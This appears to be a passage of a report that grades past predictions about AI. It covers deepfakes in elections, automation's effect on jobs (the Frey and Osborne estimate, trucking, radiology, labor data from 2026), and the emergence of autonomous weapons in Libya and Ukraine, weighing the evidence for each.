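The second experiment by Barari and colleagues gives this some support. People disagreed by party more about the authentic clips than about the fakes. Half of the Republicans believed real footage in which Barack Obama seemed to hint at a post-election deal with the Russian president, compared with 20% of the Democrats. Another real clip showed Trump urging caution about COVID-19, and 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats believed it.

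Those figures may overstate the effect of deepfakes. The researchers had told people to look for fakes, which encourages suspicion, and partisans were rejecting unwelcome news long before 2017. Measuring the liar's dividend would require knowing how many people would have disbelieved the same clips if deepfakes did not exist.

### Grades

| Prediction | Was AI capable of it? | Did people use it that way? | Did it do the stated damage? | Grade |
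|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff, 2019: viral deepfakes pollute the 2020 elections | Largely, by 2020 | Hardly at all in 2020, widely in 2026 | Not in 2020; many misleading advertisements in 2026 | Happened in a smaller or different form |
| Citron, 2019, and Chesney and Citron, 2019: a deepfake tips an election | Yes | Yes, most clearly in Slovakia | Not shown in any election | Cannot be judged |
| Chesney and Citron, 2019: people dismiss real footage as fake | Not needed, if people believe it is | Yes | Some, of unknown size | Happened in time |

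Schiff described deceptions that would disrupt a campaign and be hard to trace. The deepfakes of 2026 were mostly paid advertising from known sponsors, and no campaign is known to have collapsed because of them. His grade could still arguably be "happened late", since deepfakes did become common in a national election six years after the one he named.

There is no convincing evidence that a deepfake tipped any national election. The grade is still not "did not happen", because Chesney and Citron wrote about elections in general, and the evidence is too thin to rule out Slovakia or some small race that nobody examined. That grade would be fair if they had written only about American presidential elections. Their condition that the deepfake be well executed and well timed also makes the claim harder to refute, because anyone can say that a failed deepfake did not meet it.

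The skeptics were more accurate about 2020, but their record since then is mixed. Hwang correctly expected crude deepfakes to become easy to make. But detection did not contain them in 2026, when sponsors could legally put them on television, and the most visible users have been ordinary campaigns, not the sophisticated operators he considered the greater threat. The skeptics have been most accurate about the third link, since six years of better and cheaper fakes have not produced a clear case of a changed election result.

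## Did automation cause the job losses that were forecast?

The best-known number in the debate about automation and work comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of "computerisation", meaning that computer-controlled equipment could take them over. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford University, released the study as a working paper in 2013 and published it in a journal in 2017. By August 2019 it had more than 4,100 citations, according to *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019), and researchers had used its probabilities to estimate the risk to jobs in Germany, Japan, South Africa and dozens of developing countries.

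The 47% is an exposure estimate, which measures how much of a job's work a technology could do. People quoted it as a forecast of job losses, but exposed jobs may not be lost. An employer may decide that the machine costs too much, give the worker other tasks, or sell so much more at a lower price that it needs extra staff.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Frey and Osborne started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks, skills and working conditions of about 900 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked 70 occupations that they felt sure about and labeled each one by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they thought the best equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. Of the 70 occupations, 37 got a 1.

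Next they chose nine O*NET ratings to represent three kinds of work that machines did badly. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence.

They then trained a model to find how the nine ratings went with the 70 labels. The model gives each occupation a score, f, and turns it into a probability:

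P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70%. The score doesn't have to rise or fall steadily with each rating, so originality, for example, could matter more in jobs that also require persuasion.

To test the model, the researchers trained it on half of the 70 occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits. Given one occupation labeled 1 and another labeled 0, the model ranked the pair correctly about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the researchers labeled the occupations consistently, but not that the labels were correct, because the test compared the model only with the researchers' own opinions.

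Finally, they ran the model on all 702 occupations they had data for, covering 138 million jobs. They called an occupation high-risk if its estimated probability of automation was at least 0.7, low-risk if it was below 0.3, and medium-risk if it was in between. 47% of jobs were in high-risk occupations, 19% in medium-risk and 33% in low-risk.

The headline number depends heavily on the 0.7 cutoff, which is arbitrary. Coelli and Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, found that the high-risk share was 64% with a cutoff of 0.5 and 31% with a cutoff of 0.9. They also questioned the Oxford group's labels, which marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable although the job includes interviewing staff and interpreting a company's results. The instruction to assume that enough data was available left out part of the work, since many of the professionals whose jobs were labelled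 automatable spend much of their time collecting information. The model also gave higher probabilities of automation to occupations that needed more manual dexterity, although dexterity was supposed to be an obstacle to automation.

### Was it a prediction?

After other researchers had published much lower estimates, Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote in *Automation and the future of work*, "Our study wasn't even a prediction." They said that they had measured exposure and given no timeline. They added that over 40% of the workforce was in agriculture in 1900, compared with less than 2% now, so someone estimating the reach of new machines in 1900 might well have arrived at a figure similar to theirs.

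In a passage on the limitations of their 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne said they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they listed wages, regulation and public resistance among the factors they had left out. But they also wrote that the high-risk jobs might be automatable within "perhaps a decade or two", that readers could treat the probability scale as "a rough timeline", and that occupations with high probabilities were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They expected the first wave to replace most workers in transportation and logistics and the bulk of office support staff, and they said they would argue that "legal writing and truck driving will soon be automated".

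These sentences specify occupations, an outcome and a time, however vague. That makes them predictions, whether or not the 47% figure is one, and they deserve a separate grade. Under the grading rule, "soon" means five years, so they came due in 2018.

The lower estimates came from researchers at the University of Mannheim, who estimated that 9% of jobs were exposed, and from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which estimated 14%. Both teams argued that people in the same occupation do different tasks, so a machine that replaces one accountant may not replace another. Osborne and Frey replied that cashiers and taxi drivers do much the same work everywhere. They also objected that the Mannheim model used workers' sex, age and education, and so gave a taxi driver with a doctorate a lower risk of being replaced by self-driving cars than one without. Coelli and Borland gave some support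 to Osborne and Frey's first point, that work varies little within such occupations. They traced the Mannheim team's lower figure mainly to coarse data, which lumped hundreds of occupations into 39 groups.

The reply was weaker on waiters. The human experts had labeled the job as not automatable, but the model classified it as automatable. Osborne and Frey said that events had proved the model right because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, had opened. One chain is little evidence about such a large occupation, and Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019.

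### Three checks against employment data

Coelli and Borland compared the automation probabilities of 701 occupations with changes in US employment from 2013 to 2018, giving more weight to larger occupations. They tested whether employment had grown more slowly in occupations with higher probabilities, since it would have been unfair to test whether 47% of jobs had disappeared. Over the five years, employment in an occupation with a probability of 1 grew about 6.6 percentage points less than in one with a probability of 0.

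But economists could already predict that with categories they had used since 2003, which sorted jobs by whether the work was routine and whether it was manual or mental. Routine office and sales jobs had grown by about 1%, while the other three groups had grown by 11% or 12%. Once Coelli and Borland took these categories into account, the gap shrank to 2.7 points, which could easily be chance, so the Oxford probabilities added nothing measurable to the older categories.

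Total employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4% over the five years, compared with 10.9% in the rest. The number of personal care aides, whom the model had placed in the high-risk group, rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

In a 2022 article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel examined 27 occupations that well-known books and papers had cited as examples of jobs threatened by robots and AI, including truck drivers, translators, lawyers and fast-food workers. Their combined employment grew 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, close to the 7.8% that the Bureau had projected and slightly more than the 6.6% for all jobs. Employment grew 13.9% in the occupations that older computer technology had probably not affected, but only 2.7% in those already exposed to office software and the internet.

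Handel also calculated that a 47% loss in 20 years would require employment to fall by roughly a quarter in each decade. Only 15% of occupations shrank that fast from 1999 to 2018, and they held just 9% of jobs in 1999. Frey and Osborne never forecast a 47% fall in employment, but the comparison does count against the popular reading of their number, in which almost half the workforce would go through what typists and telephone operators had. The comparison is also limited because Handel's period began before their paper and ended before chatbots could write usable text.

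The most recent check is *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. It compared employment changes across the 2013 risk groups from 2019 to 2024, a period that includes two years of such chatbots. On average, employment fell 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, and rose 8% in low-risk ones. At first sight, these results modestly support Frey and Osborne's forecast.

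The result is fragile, however. It covers 70 occupations, which the economists took from Microsoft researchers' lists of the occupations where the company's chatbot, Copilot, was most and least applicable. Jobs in the middle are missing. The averages are also unweighted, so fashion models count as much as the roughly 3 million customer service representatives. Employment of models rose 131%. The average change in employment for the other 35 high-risk occupations is about −6%, the same as for the moderate group. In the low-risk group, employment of prosthodontists, a small dental specialty, grew 55%, and removing them cuts the group's average from 8% to about 5%.

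Medians are less sensitive to such outliers. The median occupation shrank by 3.5% in the high-risk group and 7.5% in the moderate-risk group, and grew by 0.5% in the low-risk group. Employment fell in 58% of high-risk occupations, 61% of moderate-risk ones and 50% of low-risk ones. Risk group alone was only slightly better than a coin toss at predicting whether an occupation would shrink. The pandemic, which began a year into the period, adds further noise.

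### Forecasts with dates

Several organizations did give numbers and deadlines. The World Economic Forum surveyed large employers about the jobs they expected to cut and create. Its report *The Future of Jobs* (2016) forecast that 15 economies would lose 7.1 million jobs to disruptive change between 2015 and 2020 and gain 2 million, a net loss of 5.1 million, or less than 0.3% of their roughly 1.86 billion workers. The 2018 edition forecast that change would displace 75 million jobs and create 133 million by 2022, and the 2020 edition forecast 85 million displaced and 97 million created by 2025. Both later editions therefore forecast a net gain in jobs, although their displacement figures alone could suggest mass unemployment.

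It is hard to say whether these forecasts came true, because statistical agencies record how many people work in an occupation but not why jobs end, and because the pandemic destroyed far more jobs in 2020 than the Forum had expected technology to. But the Forum also asked employers what share of work machines did, and their forecasts of that share can be checked against later surveys. In 2018 employers put the share at 29% and expected 42% by 2022. In 2020 they put it at 33% and expected 47% by 2025. In 2023 they put it at 34%, so they had badly overestimated how fast they would automate.

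The research company Forrester made a bolder forecast in 2016, that intelligent software and robots would eliminate 6% of US jobs by 2021, starting with customer service. By Handel's figures, the occupations that shrank by more than 5% from 1999 to 2018 lost jobs equal to 7.4% of all employment in 1999, from every cause including trade and offshoring. That is about 2% in five years, a third of what Forrester expected from AI alone. Employment of customer service representatives rose 32% between 2008 and 2018, and despite the pandemic the United States had more jobs at the end of 2021 than in 2016. In *The Future of Jobs, 2027* (2017), Forrester forecast a net loss of 7%, but by 2027 rather than 2021.

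Gartner was more optimistic, predicting in December 2017 that AI would eliminate 1.8 million jobs and create 2.3 million by 2020. No one has counted the jobs that AI created or eliminated in those years, so the forecast cannot be checked.

The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, estimated in *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017) that automation could displace between 400 million and 800 million people worldwide by 2030. The upper figure assumed that employers would adopt the technology as fast as McKinsey thought possible. It is too early to score the estimate because 2030 is still four years away, but no country's statistics so far show losses on the scale that the lower figure would require.

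### Truck drivers

Truck driving was forecasters' favorite example, partly because so many people did it and self-driving cars were already on public roads. President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2016 that automated vehicles might threaten or substantially change 2.2 million to 3.1 million US jobs, but gave no date. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, said in *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport* (2017) that driverless trucks could make up to 4.4 million of a projected 6.4 million drivers in the United States and Europe redundant by 2030.

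The United States had 1.80 million drivers of heavy and tractor-trailer trucks in 2008 and 1.96 million in 2018, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The occupation had therefore grown by about 9% by the end of the period Frey and Osborne described as "soon". It had 2.03 million drivers by 2019, and the Bureau projected slight further growth to 2029.

The trucking forecasts failed at the first step, because no truck could yet do the job. The company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston only in the spring of 2025, and within weeks it put a human observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. Some estimates also counted too many jobs. Handel notes that writers sometimes used the 3 million jobs in a broad category that includes delivery drivers, although self-driving trucks are best suited to long highway routes. Even some drivers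 of heavy trucks do other work, such as delivering cement to building sites.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than humans within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). Both deadlines have now passed.

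The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, says Hinton had the expertise to forecast that AI would take over diagnosis from scans, but not to advise people to stop training radiologists. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis. But his advice and his coyote comparison make sense only if radiologists were about to lose their work, and many people understandably took him to mean that.

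The part of the forecast about image analysis looked right at first. Within a year, researchers had released CheXNet, a program trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But Mousa wrote that even in 2025, most such programs could look for only one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have had to switch among dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. General-purpose models may be reducing that obstacle. In September 2026, the journal Science published one for medical imaging from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026).

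Radiology employment grew, contrary to what Hinton had implied. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, an economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Radiology residency programs offered a record 1,208 places that year. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology employment will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

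Radiologists' share of US doctors fell from 4.55% in 2010 to 4.26% in 2019. Most of that decline came before 2016, so neither Hinton's prediction nor the programs that appeared afterward explains it.

Radiologists kept their jobs partly because reading scans takes up only about a third of their time, by an estimate Gans quotes. They also supervise scans, advise other doctors and teach. If AI halved their reading time, it would free one-sixth of their working hours, and a 20% rise in their total work would fill those hours again. Radiology case loads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans faster and cheaper. The law also protects the job, since Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

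Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, describes a San Francisco Bay Area with about 600 fewer radiologic technologists than a labor market of its size would normally have. This particular shortage doesn't count against Hinton's prediction, because technologists operate the scanners and he was talking about the doctors who interpret the images. Jones also raises the possibility, which neither side discussed much in 2016, that AI could leave an occupation in place while taking over the routine work on which beginners learn.

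### The labor market in 2026

Mass unemployment has not happened. The US unemployment rate was 7.2% when Frey and Osborne published their working paper in September 2013 and 4.4% in December 2025. The rate is a crude measure because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work and doesn't show whether people have moved to worse jobs. But it would still show job losses on the scale that people read into the 47%.

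The evidence of harm is better for people starting their careers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…*, published in August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement. Such a gap can open without layoffs if employers hire fewer beginners. The Banque de France found a similar pattern in October 2026. Permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen.

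Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a wider cause that affects newcomers first, such as a weak economy. The Canadian finding makes it riskier to attribute every fall in youth hiring to AI, but it doesn't refute the American finding, because the countries may differ and the Stanford study compares more exposed jobs with less exposed ones.

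Call centers may be the clearest case of an entire industry shrinking. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually at lower pay. However, The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that, according to the Philippine industry's own association, companies there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, so some of the decline in rich countries could be work that moved abroad.

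AI can also lead employers to cut jobs without taking over the work. US employers announced 300,749 job cuts in the first four months of 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited by Broady and colleagues. The firm suggested that technology companies were cutting staff partly to pay for AI, whether or not AI could replace those workers. Few forecasters from 2015 to 2020 had considered that companies might cut jobs to fund AI.

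### Grades

| Prediction | Due | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: computers replace high-risk occupations "relatively soon" | 2018 | Employment in them grew about 7% | Did not happen |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: 47% of jobs automatable in "a decade or two" | 2033 at the latest | The figure measures exposure, not losses | Cannot be judged |
| World Economic Forum, 2016: net loss of 5.1 million jobs | 2020 | Nobody counted losses by cause, and the pandemic swamped them | Cannot be judged |
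| World Economic Forum, 2018 and 2020: 75 million and 85 million jobs displaced | 2022 and 2025 | No count exists, but employers automated far less than they had expected | Cannot be judged |
| Forrester, 2016: AI eliminates 6% of US jobs | 2021 | Total employment rose | Did not happen |
| Gartner, 2017: AI eliminates 1.8 million jobs and creates 2.3 million | 2020 | No count exists | Cannot be judged |
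| Hinton, 2016: AI makes radiologists unnecessary | 2026 | Their number rose about 10% | Did not happen |
| McKinsey, 2017, and International Transport Forum, 2017 | 2030 | The date is still ahead | Cannot be judged |

Hinton's grade is for the harm his advice implied. Anyone who accepts the later clarification would instead be grading a forecast of what AI could do, which was correct for single conditions but is unproven for the full range of what a radiologist reads. Forrester's grade is the most certain in the table because the predicted job loss was well above even a generous estimate of the jobs lost to AI by 2021.

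### Wrong, early, or wrong about which jobs?

Some of the forecasts may only have been early. Forrester expected customer service to be affected first, and call center employment did begin to fall, but two years after Forrester's deadline and by much less than it predicted. Driverless trucks now exist. But a date is part of a forecast, and anyone who relied on the forecast to choose a career needed the date to be roughly right. A student who avoided radiology in 2016 gave up a well-paid job for which demand was still growing ten years later.

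Frey and Osborne's list of occupations has aged in a more interesting way. They thought that creative and social work would hold out longest, and that computers would mainly replace low-wage, low-skill labor in the near future. Chatbots turned out to be good at writing and conversation but useless for laying concrete. The Microsoft researchers measured this from 200,000 conversations with Copilot in 2024, scoring each occupation by how much of its work people were successfully using the chatbot to do. These scores are exposure estimates too, and they often disagree with the ones from 2013:

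| Occupation | Probability of automation (2013) | Copilot score (2024) | US employment, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 0.40 | −51% |
| Cement masons and concrete finishers | 0.94 | 0.01 | +5% |
| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.01 | +5% |
| Proofreaders and copy markers | 0.84 | 0.38 | −33% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | 0.44 | −7% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 0.49 | −9% |
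| Mathematicians | 0.05 | 0.39 | −16% |
| Writers and authors | 0.04 | 0.45 | +4% |

The two measures agree about telemarketers and proofreaders, whose employment fell steeply. They disagree about masons and roofers, and there the newer score looks more accurate. Yet the newer scores don't predict job losses well either. From 2019 to 2024, total employment rose by about 4% in the 38 matched occupations where Copilot was most applicable and fell by about 1% in the 35 where it was least applicable. If exposure alone destroyed jobs, employment should have fallen in the first group and risen in the second. Employment in the first group did fall in 2024, but too slightly to count as a turning point.

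A forecast that AI would reduce employment in an occupation can seem correct even if AI had little to do with the decline. Telemarketers had one of the highest probabilities of automation in the 2013 list, and their employment halved between 2008 and 2018. But Bureau of Labor Statistics research attributed that fall mostly to do-not-call registries and caller ID. Employment of computer programmers fell 41% over the same decade, but Handel warns that offshoring makes it hard to attribute that decline to automation or AI.

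## Did autonomous weapons appear when and as predicted?

In July 2015, at the opening of a major AI conference, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The copy circulated by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from researchers in the field. The online version, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), has since collected 34,378.

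The signatories defined autonomous weapons as ones that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet set criteria. They excluded cruise missiles and drones whose human pilots make all the targeting decisions.

The signatories forecast a capability when they wrote that deployment was feasible "within years, not decades", in practice if not in law. They also wrote that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead. Autonomous weapons would end up as common as Kalashnikov rifles because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare or expensive materials. It would then be only a matter of time before they reached the black market and the hands of terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories also called such weapons "ideal" for assassinations, destabilizing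 nations, subduing populations and killing members of a particular ethnic group. This claim describes what the weapons would suit, so it is closer to a warning than to a prediction.

Only the claim about feasibility includes a timeframe. "Years, not decades" most naturally means less than ten years or so, which gives a deadline of July 2025. The grading rule sets a deadline of December 2026 for the other claims.

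### The 2017 letter, a film and the doubters

In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries sent the United Nations a second letter, reprinted in full in IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They warned that autonomous weapons would permit war "at a scale greater than ever" and at speeds people could not follow. They also feared that despots and terrorists would use the weapons against innocent people, and that hackers would take control of them. They gave no date for these predictions and wrote only, "We do not have long to act."

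Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor who helped organize the letter, told the magazine that in the short term he worried more about "stupid AI than smart AI", because armies would give life-and-death decisions to machines that could not comply with the laws of war. He thought the industrialized war that the founders described would come later.

That November, the institute that hosted the 2015 letter released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with Russell's help. In it, palm-sized drones with face recognition and a small explosive charge kill politicians at the US Capitol and then university students. At the end, Russell tells viewers that the necessary technologies already exist. The film is fiction and doesn't say when its events would happen, so it counts as a warning.

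Most of the doubts that IEEE Spectrum reported concerned the proposed ban. Ryan Gariepy, the first person to sign the 2017 letter, could not name any defining feature of a fully autonomous weapon that an outside inspector could easily check. Mary-Anne Williams, a roboticist who had signed in 2015, worried that a ban would leave countries such as Australia vulnerable to those that ignored it.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, disputed the forecast in a reply to the film that December. He doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction. He also argued that defenses were available, and that terrorists would struggle to obtain military weapons or coordinate attacks on that scale. He was mainly questioning the second of the three links in a harm prediction, whether anyone would use the technology that way.

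### Libya, 2020

In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Libyan government in Tripoli had pursued the convoys and retreating fighters of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar, the year before. The panel said these forces used combat drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. It described the autonomous weapons as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

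Because the panel wrote "or", it is unclear which machines did the hunting. Its remark about programming doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 chose a target on any particular day. The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2. The manufacturer's chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

Retellings of the panel's report were often more definite than the report itself. In *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, Kahn (2021) wrote that, according to the panel, the Kargu-2 "was likely used to track and target fleeing fighters". He also mentioned reports that Azerbaijan had used similar munitions against Armenia, and that Israel had used autonomous guns in its latest conflict with Hamas. Many such weapons can also run under an operator's control, so their presence on a battlefield doesn't show whether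 a person or the weapon chose the targets.

### Bakhmut

The next claim became public in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about an experiment near the city of Bakhmut some two years earlier. Quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which software searched a set area for targets and attacked whatever it found. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that there were ten drones and at least two soldiers died. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks this was probably the first time that autonomous drones had killed people.

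The only source for this account is a man who makes drones. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) reported that he gave it at a press event organized by a Ukrainian embassy, and that he described what happened as a test that never led to wider use. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) treated the story as an arms maker's claim.

The evidence that the autonomous drones killed anyone is also indirect. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. Kokhanovskyy's side concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them, but artillery and piloted drones were also killing people on that front line, so the bodies are weak evidence for that conclusion.

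The year of the experiment is uncertain. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. The best-known one around Bakhmut was in the summer of 2023, three years before the interview.

### Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for an attack on July 6, 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. In August The New York Times reported that the drone had been flying without an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the findings of the Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of that drone and others:

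- The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
- The drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer's memory was not encrypted. It held images of the terrain, which could keep the drone on course, and code showing what kinds of objects the drone had learned to recognize and attack.

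The missing antennas and the radio silence show only that nobody was steering the drone. A cruise missile can also fly to its target without an operator, and the 2015 signatories didn't count cruise missiles as autonomous weapons. The drone differs from a cruise missile in its code. If the investigators read the code correctly, Russian operators sent the drone to a particular gas station and left the software to find a propane tank there.

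That part of the evidence comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones with the same computer inside, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Russia has not acknowledged the incident, according to *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026). Some outside confirmation comes from Nvidia, which identified its product from the reporters' photographs, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Ukraine had also found similar wreckage before July 6, and says Russia had been testing such drones over the city since May.

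The drone never reached a propane tank. It failed to get around a building and blew up near civilians sheltering there, killing three people whom neither the operators nor the software had selected. This is close to what Walsh feared in 2017.

### Three events, each called the first

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the Zaporizhzhia attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". Neither claim rules out earlier killings of soldiers by autonomous Ukrainian drones, or by a Turkish drone in Libya.

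The date also depends on what "select" means. UN guidance uses nearly the same definition as the 2015 letter, but the UN's disarmament office says there is no generally accepted definition, according to InternetUA. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects. People choose the area and the kind of target, and the machine finds the individual radar. The drone in Zaporizhzhia did much the same with propane tanks. If the Harpy counts as an autonomous weapon, the signatories of the 2015 letter were predicting something that already existed.

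| What the weapon must have done | Earliest case | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Been able to find and attack an object of a given kind by itself | Anti-radar drones such as the Harpy | 1990s |
| Gone into battle able to attack without a link to an operator, as a small quadcopter | Kargu-2 in Libya, if the UN panel is right | 2020 |
| Found and killed people by itself | Bakhmut, if Kokhanovskyy is right | 2023 or 2024 |
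| Killed civilians after its operators had left the final target to software | Zaporizhzhia | July 2026 |
| Decided where to fight as well as what to attack | None known | None |

The strictest definition suits governments that want to keep their weapons. Kahn wrote in 2021 that China had supported a binding agreement but had tried to define autonomous weapons so narrowly that a ban would not cover much of the equipment it was developing.

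### An arms race with few weapons in use

Several countries are now competing to build these weapons. Russia has been testing them over Zaporizhzhia, and Ukraine's former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine was testing its own in Crimea. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. By 2021, China had sold Pakistan drones that could attack autonomously. Pakistan favored a ban, but said that without a universal one it needed such weapons to counter India's. The signatories expected this reasoning to drive an arms race.

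The prediction that materials would be no obstacle was also right. Nvidia does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia, but it concedes that resellers offer the device widely and that it can't trace each one. In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding one in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, long after Western countries had restricted such exports.

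Autonomous weapons are nowhere near as common as Kalashnikovs. Activists who want to ban them say armies have used them only in select instances, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Meduza reported that Russia and Ukraine had used machine vision on a large scale only for the last part of an attack, when the drone locks onto a target its operator has already chosen. The cheap, mass-produced weapon of their war is therefore a remotely piloted drone, which the 2015 definition excludes.

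Campaigners may have contributed to the slow adoption, but there are also military reasons for it. Drones that attack anything in an area can kill their own side's soldiers or civilians, so each mission takes careful planning. It is also unclear whether Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters chose and hit targets as well as human pilots do. A Ukrainian commander said his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions. However, jamming gives armies a reason to adopt autonomous drones, since a drone that doesn't need a radio link can keep attacking when the enemy blocks the signal.

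### Uses with no documented case

By December 2026, there was no documented case of anyone selling an autonomous weapon on the black market, of terrorists using one, of a government using them to subdue its population, or of anyone using them to kill members of an ethnic group. Nothing like the attacks in *Slaughterbots* had happened. In 2021 Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was still warning that small drones attacking in swarms would be "a poor man's weapon of mass destruction" for terrorists and criminals.

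The closest thing to an autonomous assassination is probably the killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020. The New York Times later reported that Israeli agents used a truck-mounted machine gun with AI that corrected for the delay in the satellite link. A remote operator aimed and fired the gun, so it was not autonomous under the 2015 definition.

A massacre by a swarm of drones would be hard to hide, so the lack of any record is good evidence that none has taken place. But a single assassination by an autonomous drone could have gone unrecognized, because the drone might look like a piloted one if its computer did not survive. Investigators learned how the Russian drones worked partly because some of them failed to explode.

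### Software that recommends targets

AI has also contributed to deaths by suggesting targets to human commanders, a use the letters hardly mentioned. Project Maven, a Pentagon program, trains software to find people and vehicles in drone video and other images. The US military introduced the software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, four months after the founders' letter. Google, the program's first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests about its involvement, and the software company Palantir took over.

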